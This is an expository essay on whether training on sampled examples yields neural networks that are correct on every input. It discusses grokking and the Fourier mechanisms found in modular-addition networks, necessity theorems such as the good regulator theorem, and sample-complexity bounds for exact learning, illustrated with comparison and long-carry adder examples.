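# Whether average-case training can yield mechanisms that are correct on every input

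## Correct on average and correct on every input

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make its outputs match a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the mean error on these examples, then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. Many such steps can turn a random function into one that adds numbers or steers a robot. But some uses of a network, and some theorems about what a capable system must contain, require an *exact* network, one that gives the right output on every valid input, however rare or long. Researchers disagree about when training on samples produces an exact network and when it produces one that is right on nearly all inputs but not every one.

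### Two measures of error

Both measures start from a loss ℓ(f, x), a number for how badly the network f does on the input x. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out the two aims that a developer might pursue with it. The average-case loss is the expected value of ℓ when a probability distribution μ supplies the inputs:

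L(f, μ) = E[ℓ(f, x)], with x drawn from μ.

With the zero-one loss, the expected loss L is the probability of a wrong answer. The training distribution is the distribution that the training examples are drawn from. Developers can rarely compute L, so training lowers the mean loss on n sampled examples instead. For a network fixed in advance, the gap between this sample mean and L shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, with overwhelming probability. Much of statistical learning theory shows that a similar bound holds when the choice of network depends on the sample.

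The worst-case loss replaces the expectation with a supremum, the least upper bound over all valid inputs:

W(f) = sup ℓ(f, x), over every valid x.

With the zero-one loss, W(f) is 0 if the network is correct on every input and 1 if it makes even one mistake.

The average-case loss L(f, ρ) is at most the worst-case loss W(f) for every input distribution ρ, because an average cannot exceed an upper bound on the values being averaged. Conversely, if a distribution puts all its probability on one input x, its average-case loss is ℓ(f, x), and some choice of x brings this arbitrarily close to W(f). The worst-case loss therefore equals the largest average-case loss that any input distribution can produce, so success in the worst case means success under every distribution. György and colleagues conclude that good results on a fixed set of benchmarks, each with its own distribution, do not show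 that a general-purpose system will succeed in use, because its developer does not know which inputs it will receive.

A mechanism is correct on every valid input if its average zero-one loss is below p, the smallest probability that the distribution gives to any valid input. This is because a single mistake adds at least p to the average. How much this helps depends on p, which varies enormously with the domain, the set of valid inputs.

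### Three kinds of domain

Some domains are small enough to list every input. The standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this modulus, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained small networks on 30% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. A computer can check all the pairs in moments. If all pairs are equally likely, an average error rate below 1 in 12,769, or about 0.008%, means that the network is correct on every pair.

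Ordinary addition of numbers with up to 50 digits is also a finite task, but it has 10^100 possible input pairs. "Every input" still has a definite meaning, but nobody can test every pair, and testing a random sample is a poor substitute. If n random tests all pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. After a billion passed tests, the answers to some 10^91 pairs could still be wrong.

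Suppose an adder for numbers of up to fifty digits fails only when a carry has to pass through 20 or more columns in a row. A column passes a carry along when its two digits sum to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits, so only about one pair in 10^19 triggers the fault. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, yet the adder gets more than 10^80 pairs wrong, including 1 plus a string of fifty nines. The Neural GPU, an early network for learning arithmetic, had a similar fault. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), it handled random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training, but later diagnostics exposed failures on long carries. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) makes the general point that a guarantee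 of constant relative error can hide exponentially many failures.

The last kind of domain, such as all pairs of whole numbers or all strings over a finite alphabet, has no longest input. Each input is finite, but there are infinitely many, so neither a test set nor a single average can establish that a network is correct on all of them. Probabilities sum to one, so for any tolerance there is a length beyond which all longer inputs together have less probability than that tolerance. A network could fail on all of those longer inputs and still keep its average-case loss within the tolerance. The argument for the 12,769 pairs relied on a smallest probability p, which does not exist here.

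A physical computer has limited memory, and real networks accept inputs only up to some maximum size, so a claim about every length requires an idealized machine. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) uses "limit transformers", an idealization by Huang and colleagues with an infinite input window. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) use networks that round every number to a fixed precision and don't mark positions, so one finite set of parameters defines an output for strings of every length. Papazov and colleagues connect a small network to an external grid of symbols that grows as needed. In each case exactness is a property of the idealized machine, as it is when programmers call a sorting routine correct for lists of any length.

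### Architectures, biases and shortcuts

This debate often involves recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size. A transformer, the newer design behind today's large language models, uses attention. At each position, it computes a weight for every position it can access and gathers information from those with high weights. Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks because, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes, they run efficiently in parallel and capture long-range dependencies better in practice.

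According to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), a fixed-size state cannot hold everything that a network might later have to copy or recall, whereas attention can look it up directly. Transformers with a fixed number of layers have trouble with tasks in which each symbol updates a running state in order. Schoolbook addition in its usual form is one such task, with the carry as the running state.

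The examples alone do not determine the result, whatever the architecture. In the modular addition experiment, the training data left about 8,900 cells of the table blank, each with 113 possible answers. Every way of filling them in fits the training data equally well. The solution that training reaches depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some of these solutions over others. This bias comes partly from the architecture and partly from the training method. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero and so favours solutions with small parameters. Henry and colleagues model a different bias, towards functions that a large share of all possible parameter settings would produce.

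The *cost* of a solution is whatever quantity the bias keeps low, such as the parameter norm (the overall size of the parameters) or the description length (the number of symbols needed to write the solution down). These quantities can rank solutions differently, so saying that one rule has a lower cost than another means little unless the quantity is specified. A bias may also favour a *shortcut* over the exact rule. A shortcut fits the training distribution well but fails on other valid inputs, as the adder with the faulty long carry does.

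Most of the evidence about where these biases lead comes from two phenomena, grokking and length generalization. Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, having seen it in small transformers trained on tables of modular arithmetic and similar operations. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training set. Theorists such as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, use the term for success at *any* length after training on strings of bounded length, while experimenters can report results only for the lengths they tested. A network that groks has filled in the missing entries of a finite table, which is weak evidence about how it would perform on inputs beyond the training range, where length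 generalization is tested.

### Necessity theorems

A *necessity theorem* states that any system that meets a given success condition must have a particular internal structure. This is a stronger result than a construction, which shows that a system with that structure can succeed. Control theorists have long known that an agent can act optimally by keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but Nayebi (2026) stresses in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that such results leave open whether an agent needs one. A necessity theorem would answer that question and let an observer infer something about a system's internal structure from its performance alone.

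The good regulator theorem is a famous early attempt. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system in a random state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z determined by S and R. With a thermostat, S is the temperature outside, R the heating and Z the temperature of the room. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, as small as possible. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator chose at random between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome was more likely overall would lower the entropy, which contradicts optimality. So each state leads to a single outcome, and a regulator that still randomizes among actions with the same outcome is needlessly complex. The simplest optimal regulator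 is therefore a deterministic function of the state. This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that in some set-ups the function is constant, and a regulator that does the same thing in every state is hardly a model of the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof does not cover every good regulator, since it excludes the needlessly complex ones, as Conant and Ashby conceded.

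The theorem is hard to apply to trained networks because it assumes that the regulator minimizes entropy exactly. Entropy is an average over states, but reaching its exact minimum constrains the regulator in every state that can occur. A regulator that only came close to the minimum could fail in rare states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. More recent theorems tolerate some failure but still require good performance in every case. The best known, from *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), requires an agent's regret to stay below a bound on every goal in a family. Regret here is how far the agent's success probability falls short of the best achievable, as a fraction of that best.

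Training does not guarantee success on every goal or input. It rewards success on those in the sample, in proportion to how often they appear. A network with an average regret of 1% over a thousand equally common goals can still fail completely on ten of them. Anyone who wants to apply a necessity theorem to a trained network therefore has to show that training makes the network succeed on every goal or input, or find a theorem that requires only success on average.

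### Exactness and mechanism

Exactness concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, so a network can be exact without containing the mechanism that a theorem names. A stored table with 12,769 entries performs addition modulo 113 without error, and so does a program that adds and takes the remainder. No test of their answers could distinguish them, but only the program contains anything one would call a rule for addition. Conversely, a network may carry out the right procedure with slightly imprecise numbers and give wrong answers on a few inputs where the rounding matters.

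The same distinction appears in criticism of the good regulator theorem. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the original proof shows at most that a simple optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, not that the regulator carries out this reconstruction internally. Wentworth's repaired version reaches that conclusion only with extra conditions: information must arrive in stages, storing it must carry a penalty, and the regulator must potentially face many different problems depending on later information. Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of model, in which the model is an interpretation that an observer places on the system and may be trivial.

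Correctness on every input is stronger evidence of a general procedure when the domain is larger. A table can hold the answers for all 12,769 pairs, but no physical memory could hold 10^100 answers, and no finite table covers an unbounded domain. A finite machine that is exact on domains that large must therefore compute its answers by some general procedure. That procedure may still not be the expected one, because there are many correct ways to add.

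Research supports four positions. The first is that training finds the exact rule because it is the most efficient solution that fits the examples, as in grokked modular addition. György and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that training learns only the distinctions present in its samples, so if two rules differ only on inputs too rare to appear, the data provide no basis for favouring the right one. Papazov and colleagues hold that gradient descent can reach exactness with richer supervision or built-in structure, such as execution traces, which record the steps of an expert procedure, and an external memory to work on. Nayebi argues that low average regret over a suitable family of tasks already requires much of the structure that worst-case theorems describe, but only for the distinctions those tasks test.

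## The view that training finds the exact rule because it costs least

On the most optimistic view, a learner that favors solutions that use few resources will end up with the exact rule, because a rule that treats every input alike takes fewer resources than a collection of separate answers. The best evidence for this view is grokking in modular addition, where small networks trained on a fraction of the addition table have filled in the rest without error. Researchers have since worked out how these networks calculate their answers, and much of how training leads to that calculation.

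### The grokking experiments

Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations, most of them modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 follows 11. They trained each network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to reach almost perfect accuracy on the unseen examples.

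That run had no weight decay, so grokking does not depend on it. But when the task was to compose permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other changes the researchers tried.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, with strong weight decay. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%. The final loss shows that the network was right on every unseen pair. The loss on each pair was the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If the network prefers a wrong answer, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least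 ln 2, or about 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,940 unseen pairs would therefore make their mean loss at least about 0.00008. The actual mean was 0.00000024, more than 300 times lower.

Some of their other networks generalized without becoming exact. Three trained with a low rate of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, ended at about 99.6% accuracy, so each got about 35 unseen pairs wrong. The researchers suspect that these networks needed more training.

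### How the trained networks add

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding y to x is a rotation. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds this way on five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle of frequency k, the number x sits at the angle 2πkx/113, so counting from 0 up to 112 and back to 0 goes around k times. On each circle, the network scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and x + y. It then adds up each candidate's scores and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

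At a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. To check their account, the researchers deleted all but the five key frequencies from the network's output, and the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the internal signals that carry those five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than a uniform guess among the 113 answers.

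He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network whose every step can be followed. It adds modulo 23 with a single layer of 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron has an input weight θ(j) for every number j and an output weight ξ(j) for every possible answer j. Given x and y, the neuron calculates σ(θ(x) + θ(y)), where σ is a fixed nonlinear activation function. It adds ξ(j) times the result to the score of each answer j, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

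The weights are random before training. Afterwards, in every neuron, they follow two cosine waves:

θ(j) = α cos(ωj + φ) and ξ(j) = β cos(ωj + ψ), with ω = 2πk/23.

Both waves in a neuron have the same frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 11, and all 11 frequencies occur somewhere in the network. The input phase φ and the output phase ψ set how far each wave shifts to the side, and ψ is always 2φ.

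The doubling matters because of what the activation does to the input waves. The trained network used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the algebra is easier with squaring, σ(u) = u². Leaving out the amplitude, the two input weights add up to

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

Squaring the last factor doubles its angle and produces a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. The output weight has the same phase, so when the two multiply, one of the resulting terms loses its phase altogether. The neuron's contribution to the score of answer j is

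a cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)],

where a is a constant that combines the two amplitudes. The first term in the square brackets is the signal: whatever the phase, it is largest when j equals x + y modulo 23. The other two terms are noise that depends on φ. Among the neurons that share a frequency, the phases spread evenly round the circle, so the noise terms add up to zero while the signals reinforce one another.

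The factor in front of the brackets is the same for all neurons of a given frequency, so it does not cancel. Multiplying the signal by it leaves half the signal intact and splits the other half into two weaker waves, which peak at 2x and 2y, both wrong answers unless x and y are equal.

### The scores for modulus 23

The last step is to add up the frequencies. The sum of cos(2πkz/p) over k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p and −1/2 otherwise, so the waves combine into isolated spikes. With N neurons at each frequency, Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues gives the score of answer j as

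(aN/2) × [−1 + (p/2)·1(j = x + y) + (p/4)·1(j = 2x) + (p/4)·1(j = 2y)].

Here p is an odd prime, the equalities hold modulo p, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For p = 23, in units of aN/2, the scores are:

| Answer | Score if x ≠ y | Score if x = y |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | −1 + 11.5 = 10.5 | −1 + 11.5 + 5.75 + 5.75 = 22 |
| 2x and 2y | −1 + 5.75 = 4.75 each | (same answer as x + y) |
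| any other | −1 | −1 |

These values cover all 529 pairs. In 506 of them x and y differ, and because 23 is odd, x + y, 2x and 2y are distinct answers. The correct answer, x + y, leads the spurious peaks at 2x and 2y by 5.75 and the other 20 answers by 11.5. With x = 20 and y = 10, for example, 7 scores 10.5, 17 and 20 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1. In the remaining 23 pairs x equals y, so both spurious peaks fall on the correct answer, which leads every other answer by 23. The network is therefore right on every pair for any positive a, and a larger a only increases its confidence. The argument requires an odd modulus because with an even one, two numbers half a modulus apart would double to the same value, and the merged spurious peak would tie with the correct answer.

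The proposition assumes an idealized network with a squaring activation, exact phase doubling, and what He and colleagues call full diversification, which means that every frequency has the same number of neurons, all neurons have the same strength, and the phases cancel perfectly. A trained network can only approximate full diversification, partly because 512 neurons do not divide evenly among 11 frequencies.

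Approximating ReLU by squaring seems to do little harm. ReLU is half the sum of u and |u|, and the even spread of phases cancels the u part, leaving only the |u| part, which ignores the sign of its input just as u² does. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network, it still answered every pair correctly. When they used u or u³, which have no part that ignores sign, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than chance.

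Correctness also does not require every frequency. By the same algebra, a network with all its neurons at one frequency would still score the correct answer highest on every pair, but the smallest lead over any other answer would be about 1,500 times smaller. For 128 neurons of fixed strength, He and colleagues calculated a mean loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and less than 10^−14 with all 11. Using many frequencies makes the network more confident without larger weights, which helps when training penalizes large weights.

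This kind of account is only approximately true of a trained network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) tests the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. It requires a network and its description to agree with high probability over a distribution of inputs, and calls agreement on every input "much too strong in practice". Without a proof about the trained weights, the evidence that a network is exact comes from checking every pair of inputs, and the algorithm explains why the network passes.

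### Why gradient descent selects waves

Random initial weights contain all frequencies. He et al. show that while the weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently. Each grows faster the larger it already is and the closer its phases are to ψ = 2φ. Training also pulls the phases towards this relation, so growth and alignment accelerate each other until one frequency dominates the neuron. They compare this to a lottery in which the random initial weights are the tickets.

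Their analysis starts by decomposing the weights into waves. To explain why waves are the right components, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived them from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. For a fixed x, the data match each y with the answer x + y, which shifts the list of numbers by x places. Early in training, the data influence the gradient mainly through these shifts. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the only patterns that every shift preserves in this way. The training equations therefore separate into one small system for each frequency.

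Suppose that a neuron's weights for x, for y and for the answer contain a given frequency with strengths u, v and w, and that their phases are aligned. Then u changes at the rate

du/dt = Cvw − λu,

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay, and v and w follow matching equations. The growth term is a product of two strengths, while the decay term contains only one, so weak components shrink and strong ones take off. If the three strengths are equal, the component grows only when u is greater than λ/C. Weight decay thus acts as a threshold that most components fail to cross.

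Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by training on 80% of the pairs after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training answers, including the false ones, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it still memorized the false answers but got almost all the unseen pairs right. With λ = 0.0005, it generalized well and no longer reproduced the false answers, and with λ = 0.001, training failed to converge. The result at λ = 0.0005 strongly supports the optimistic view, because the pressure towards small weights was enough to override training examples that contradicted the rule.

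Other recent results show how much these accounts depend on the set-up. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyses networks with multiplicative hidden units, trained on the full table from extremely small weights. These networks learn one frequency after another, and learning each one removes 1/p of the initial loss. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a lone ReLU neuron can fail to settle on a single frequency, and that this happens from a whole region of starting points, so the task alone does not force the clean pattern that He and colleagues found in wide networks.

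### From memorizing to exactness

He and colleagues trained their main network on all 529 pairs, so its perfect score is no evidence about unseen inputs. To study grokking, they trained another network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. In the first stage, it memorized the training pairs, scoring 100% on them. It also scored about 70% on the other pairs, but only because it treats x + y and y + x identically, so it was right on an unseen pair whenever the reversed pair was in the training set. It failed on every pair that was new in both orders.

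In the second stage, the training loss kept pushing the weights up, while weight decay limited their growth by removing the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The loss on unseen pairs fell sharply. By about step 10,000 the training loss was close to zero, and in the final stage weight decay was the main remaining force. The weights shrank, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose slowly to 100%. The final improvement, from nearly all pairs correct to all of them, thus came mostly from weight decay.

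Nanda and colleagues divide training somewhat differently, but they too found that the rule forms before it shows in the loss. Their network memorized for 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it built the five key frequencies while the loss on training and test pairs barely changed. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured a similar effect in 20 runs with modulus 31, using a non-standard training method. Over a period fixed in advance, the networks got every training pair right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

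Grokking requires weight decay that is neither too weak nor too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps this range for modulus 23 with 7,560 runs that combine different learning rates and weight decays. In its examples, a network with weak weight decay memorized, one with a moderate value grokked, and one with a high value fitted the training pairs but later lost that fit. A run counted as grokking if it ended above 90% accuracy on the 161 held-out pairs, so it could still get up to 16 of them wrong. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies a 12,000-parameter network that adds modulo 10, and also finds that generalization depends on weight decay and on the share of the addition table in the training set.

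### The general argument from cost

Nanda and colleagues also make the case without mentioning waves. A network that memorizes needs more capacity for every additional training example, whereas a rule needs the same capacity however many examples it covers. Beyond some number of examples, the rule needs less capacity than memorizing them all, and a learner that favours solutions with lower capacity requirements will switch to it.

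The exact rule has a much shorter description than a list of the training answers. Listing the roughly 3,800 answers takes about 26,000 bits, while a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder fits on one short line. But weight decay penalizes the parameter norm rather than description length, and theorists disagree about how far that explains grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarizes a prominent account, in which weight decay favours the generalizing circuit because it is more efficient.

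If the argument is right, more data should favour the rule, and experiments mostly support this. With modulus 113, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 10% or 20% of the table had not generalized after 40,000 passes. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately. With modulus 53, whose table is less than a quarter of the size, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized only when the researchers made the weight decay five times stronger. The researchers suggest that memorizing so few answers incurred little penalty, and that only stronger weight decay made the rule preferable.

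However, the number of examples cannot be the whole explanation. With modulus 401, 10% of the table is about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as the network for modulus 113 needed, yet networks trained on these pairs memorized them and never generalized. Either the rule costs more when the modulus is larger, or it is harder to find.

The argument is not specific to neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data. They suggest it may occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

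Which rules count as simple depends on the learner. One proposed measure of simplicity was sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, with flatter solutions counting as simpler. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports evidence against this measure. Weight decay led to grokking in nearly all of the modular arithmetic settings, although it often arrived at sharper solutions. Networks can also fail to learn a rule that has a short formula. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table and 100,000 training steps. The rule is short in algebraic notation, but it may be complex for a transformer, or too hard to reach by gradient descent. The optimistic argument therefore needs evidence in each case that the exact rule is simple for that learner.

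### A finite table and a single modulus

Critics can object that modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because the domain is finite and the training pairs are a uniform random sample, so no valid input is rare. When 30% of the table for modulus 113 is used for training, each number appears about 34 times in each position, and the unseen pairs are scattered among the training pairs.

Existing theory relies on the same uniformity. Wang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that for any given x, every y and every answer is equally likely. They also estimate the error from leaving out pairs at random, but this estimate does not cover a sample that systematically neglects some inputs. Even mild imbalance had a visible effect in He and colleagues' grokking experiment. Their network first learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, while its accuracy on those that appeared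 in only one order fell to zero. It learned the latter pairs later.

Optimists can answer that uniform sampling did not supply the answers for inputs missing from the sample. György and colleagues' point about such inputs applies here too, yet the networks found the right rule, so the preference for it must have come from the learner.

Networks can also generalize when the gaps in the training data are not scattered. In its runs with modulus 23, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* used a training set that covered only 16 of the 23 possible differences between the two numbers. With suitable settings, the networks still generalized to the other seven. However, each number appeared equally often, so the runs tested new combinations of familiar symbols, not rare symbols.

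The finite domain is a more serious limitation. The argument should get stronger as the domain grows, since a table grows with it and a general rule need not. But exactness becomes much harder to confirm. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, which has 10 billion possible pairs, and gave it new random pairs at every step. Its training and test losses coincided throughout, but neither could rule out errors on rare pairs.

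Whether the networks learned addition is also debatable. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, once the symbols are renamed. A network that sees only abstract symbols gets the same data from both operations, so one that has learned to add modulo 96 has equally learned to multiply modulo 97. It has learned the structure that both tables share, a cycle of 96 steps. The network is exact on its own domain, but the modulus is built into its frequencies, and it has no symbols for any other numbers.

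Ordinary whole numbers do not form a cycle, so the mechanism that is exact for modular addition would be a shortcut for ordinary addition. Suppose a network learned ordinary addition only from sums below 113. The waves for modulus 113 would fit every example, but the network would then answer 0 to 100 + 13.

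## The view that training learns only what its samples distinguish

Sums below 113 are the same under ordinary addition and addition modulo 113, so examples limited to those sums can't show a learner which operation is correct. György and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to derive a lower bound on the number of random examples needed for exact learning. They conclude that researchers who want sound reasoning from a trained system should explicitly aim for correctness on every input.

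### How many examples exactness takes

Suppose that a distribution ρ supplies the inputs and that the correct rule belongs to a set H of candidates. The *disagreement mass* of two candidates h and h′ is the probability that they answer a random input differently:

q(h, h′) = P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)), with X drawn from ρ.

Let q be the smallest disagreement mass of any two distinct candidates. György and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that for every learner that sees fewer than 1/(2q) examples, H contains a rule that the learner fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

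The proof takes the two candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart. They agree on a random example with probability 1 − q, so they agree on all n examples with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at least 1 − nq. If n is below 1/(2q), this is more than 1/2. When the rules agree on all n examples, the learner receives the same labelled sample under both and returns the same result, which is wrong for at least one of them. The learner's failure probabilities under the two rules therefore sum to more than 1/2, so at least one exceeds 1/4. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so the bound still applies with a larger network or a better training algorithm.

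For a finite set of candidates, the bound is close to the best possible. If q is the smallest disagreement mass, a wrong candidate survives n random examples with probability at most (1 − q)^n ≤ e^(−nq). The probability that any wrong candidate survives is then at most |H|e^(−nq), where |H| is the number of candidates. So (1/q) × ln(|H|/ε) examples are enough to identify the correct rule with probability at least 1 − ε. Apart from the logarithm, q determines how much random data exact learning takes.

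Average-case learning has no such dependence, because confusing two nearly identical rules adds almost nothing to a learner's average error. György and colleagues give an example using strings of d bits. One rule always answers 0, and the other answers 1 for the string of all zeros and 0 for everything else. Both are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d² examples bring the average error of a linear classifier below 1/d. For d = 100, that is 10,000 examples for an error below 1%, whereas telling the two rules apart takes about 6 × 10^29 examples.

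The same reasoning applies to other kinds of data. *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (2025) studies how to recover a list of logical conditions from random assignments that satisfy them all. It constructs two lists with almost identical sets of solutions, so any algorithm that recovers such lists exactly needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

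### "At least" and "greater than"

György and colleagues' most telling example compares two m-bit numbers. One rule outputs yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other outputs yes only if the left number is larger. The rules differ only on ties, which occur with probability 2^−m when the numbers are random. For m = 32, the disagreement mass is 2^−32, so the theorem requires at least 2^31 examples, or about 2.1 billion. Even with that many, there is a 61% chance that none is a tie.

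The difficulty of telling the two rules apart depends on the distribution as well as on the rules. Here every pair can occur, yes and no are about equally common, and both rules are linear, but a learner that picks the wrong rule makes only one error in 4.3 billion random comparisons. If 1% of the training pairs were ties, the disagreement mass would be 0.01 and the bound would fall from 2.1 billion examples to 50.

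The theorem says only that each learner fails on some candidate, while a developer usually cares about one particular rule. A learner that returned "at least" whatever the data would solve that task perfectly. György and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 rules out this kind of luck for learners with suitable symmetries. A learner A is symmetric under a transformation g if transforming its training data D simply transforms the rule that it learns:

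A(gD) = gA(D).

A plain multilayer network trained by gradient descent from random weights usually has two such symmetries. It has no prior preference for any input position, and none for yes over no. Swapping the two numbers in every example turns "left is at least right" into "right is at least left", and exchanging the yes and no answers then turns that into "left is greater than right". A learner with both symmetries must therefore fail on "at least" exactly as often as on "greater than". Since the two failure probabilities sum to more than 1/2, each is more than 1/4. For other targets, the bound depends on the smallest probability that the target and one of its transformed versions disagree on a random input.

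Transformers distinguish positions, so the swap is not a symmetry for them, but their initialization favors no symbol over another. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout both numbers also reverses which is larger, so the same conclusion follows.

### Rules with no near misses

Some sets of candidates contain no rules that are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a learner considers only the maps from (x, y) to ax + by modulo a prime p. Two distinct maps, with coefficients a, b and a′, b′, agree where

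(a − a′)x + (b − b′)y = 0 modulo p.

At least one of the two differences is nonzero, so exactly p of the p² pairs satisfy the equation. The maps therefore agree on a fraction 1/p of the table, and their disagreement mass is 1 − 1/p. With p = 113, every wrong map gets about 0.9% of the pairs right. Within this class, a map with accuracy above 1/p over the whole table must be exact.

A neural network can also represent tables outside this class, such as the addition table with one cell changed, which has a disagreement mass of only 1/12,769 from the true table. If every possible table is a candidate, the theorem requires about 6,400 random examples, but the network that Nanda and colleagues trained completed the table from about 3,800.

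The two results are compatible. A training set with 30% of the table omits any given cell with probability 70%. The network predicts the same value for an omitted cell whether or not someone has altered it, so it is right on the regular table and wrong on the altered one. The theorem therefore allows a network to become exact from a small sample, but only if the learner's bias supplies what the sample omits. The bias did this in modular addition. Sceptics argue that it often does not, particularly when a simpler or more easily learned rule is right on almost every input.

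### Long carries

Ordinary addition has many such rules. For example, an adder for ten-digit numbers might compute the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right. If the digits in each of those three columns sum to 9, a carry from further right would pass through them, but the adder always computes no carry.

The adder always gets the lowest four digits of the answer right, because looking back three columns from any of them reaches the start. Each of the other seven digits is wrong only if the three columns below it each sum to 9, which has probability 1/1,000, and a carry enters those columns from below, which has probability just under 1/2. The adder therefore errs on at most about 0.35% of random sums. An exact count, which allows for several wrong digits in the same answer, gives 0.31%.

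Yet it always fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1. The units column produces a carry, and the adder passes it correctly through the next three columns. At the fifth digit from the right, it reads only columns that sum to 9, so it drops the carry and answers 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000.

Looking further back makes the adder more accurate but also harder to distinguish from an exact one:

| Columns the adder looks back | Share of random ten-digit sums it gets wrong | Examples required by the theorem |
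|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31% | about 160 |
| 5 | 0.002% | about 22,000 |
| 7 | 0.00001% | about 3.7 million |
| 9 | 0.00000005% | about 1.1 billion |

Training on random sums would soon reveal the fault in the three-column adder. But each improvement leaves less error for the next one to remove, so the pressure to improve fades well before the adder is exact.

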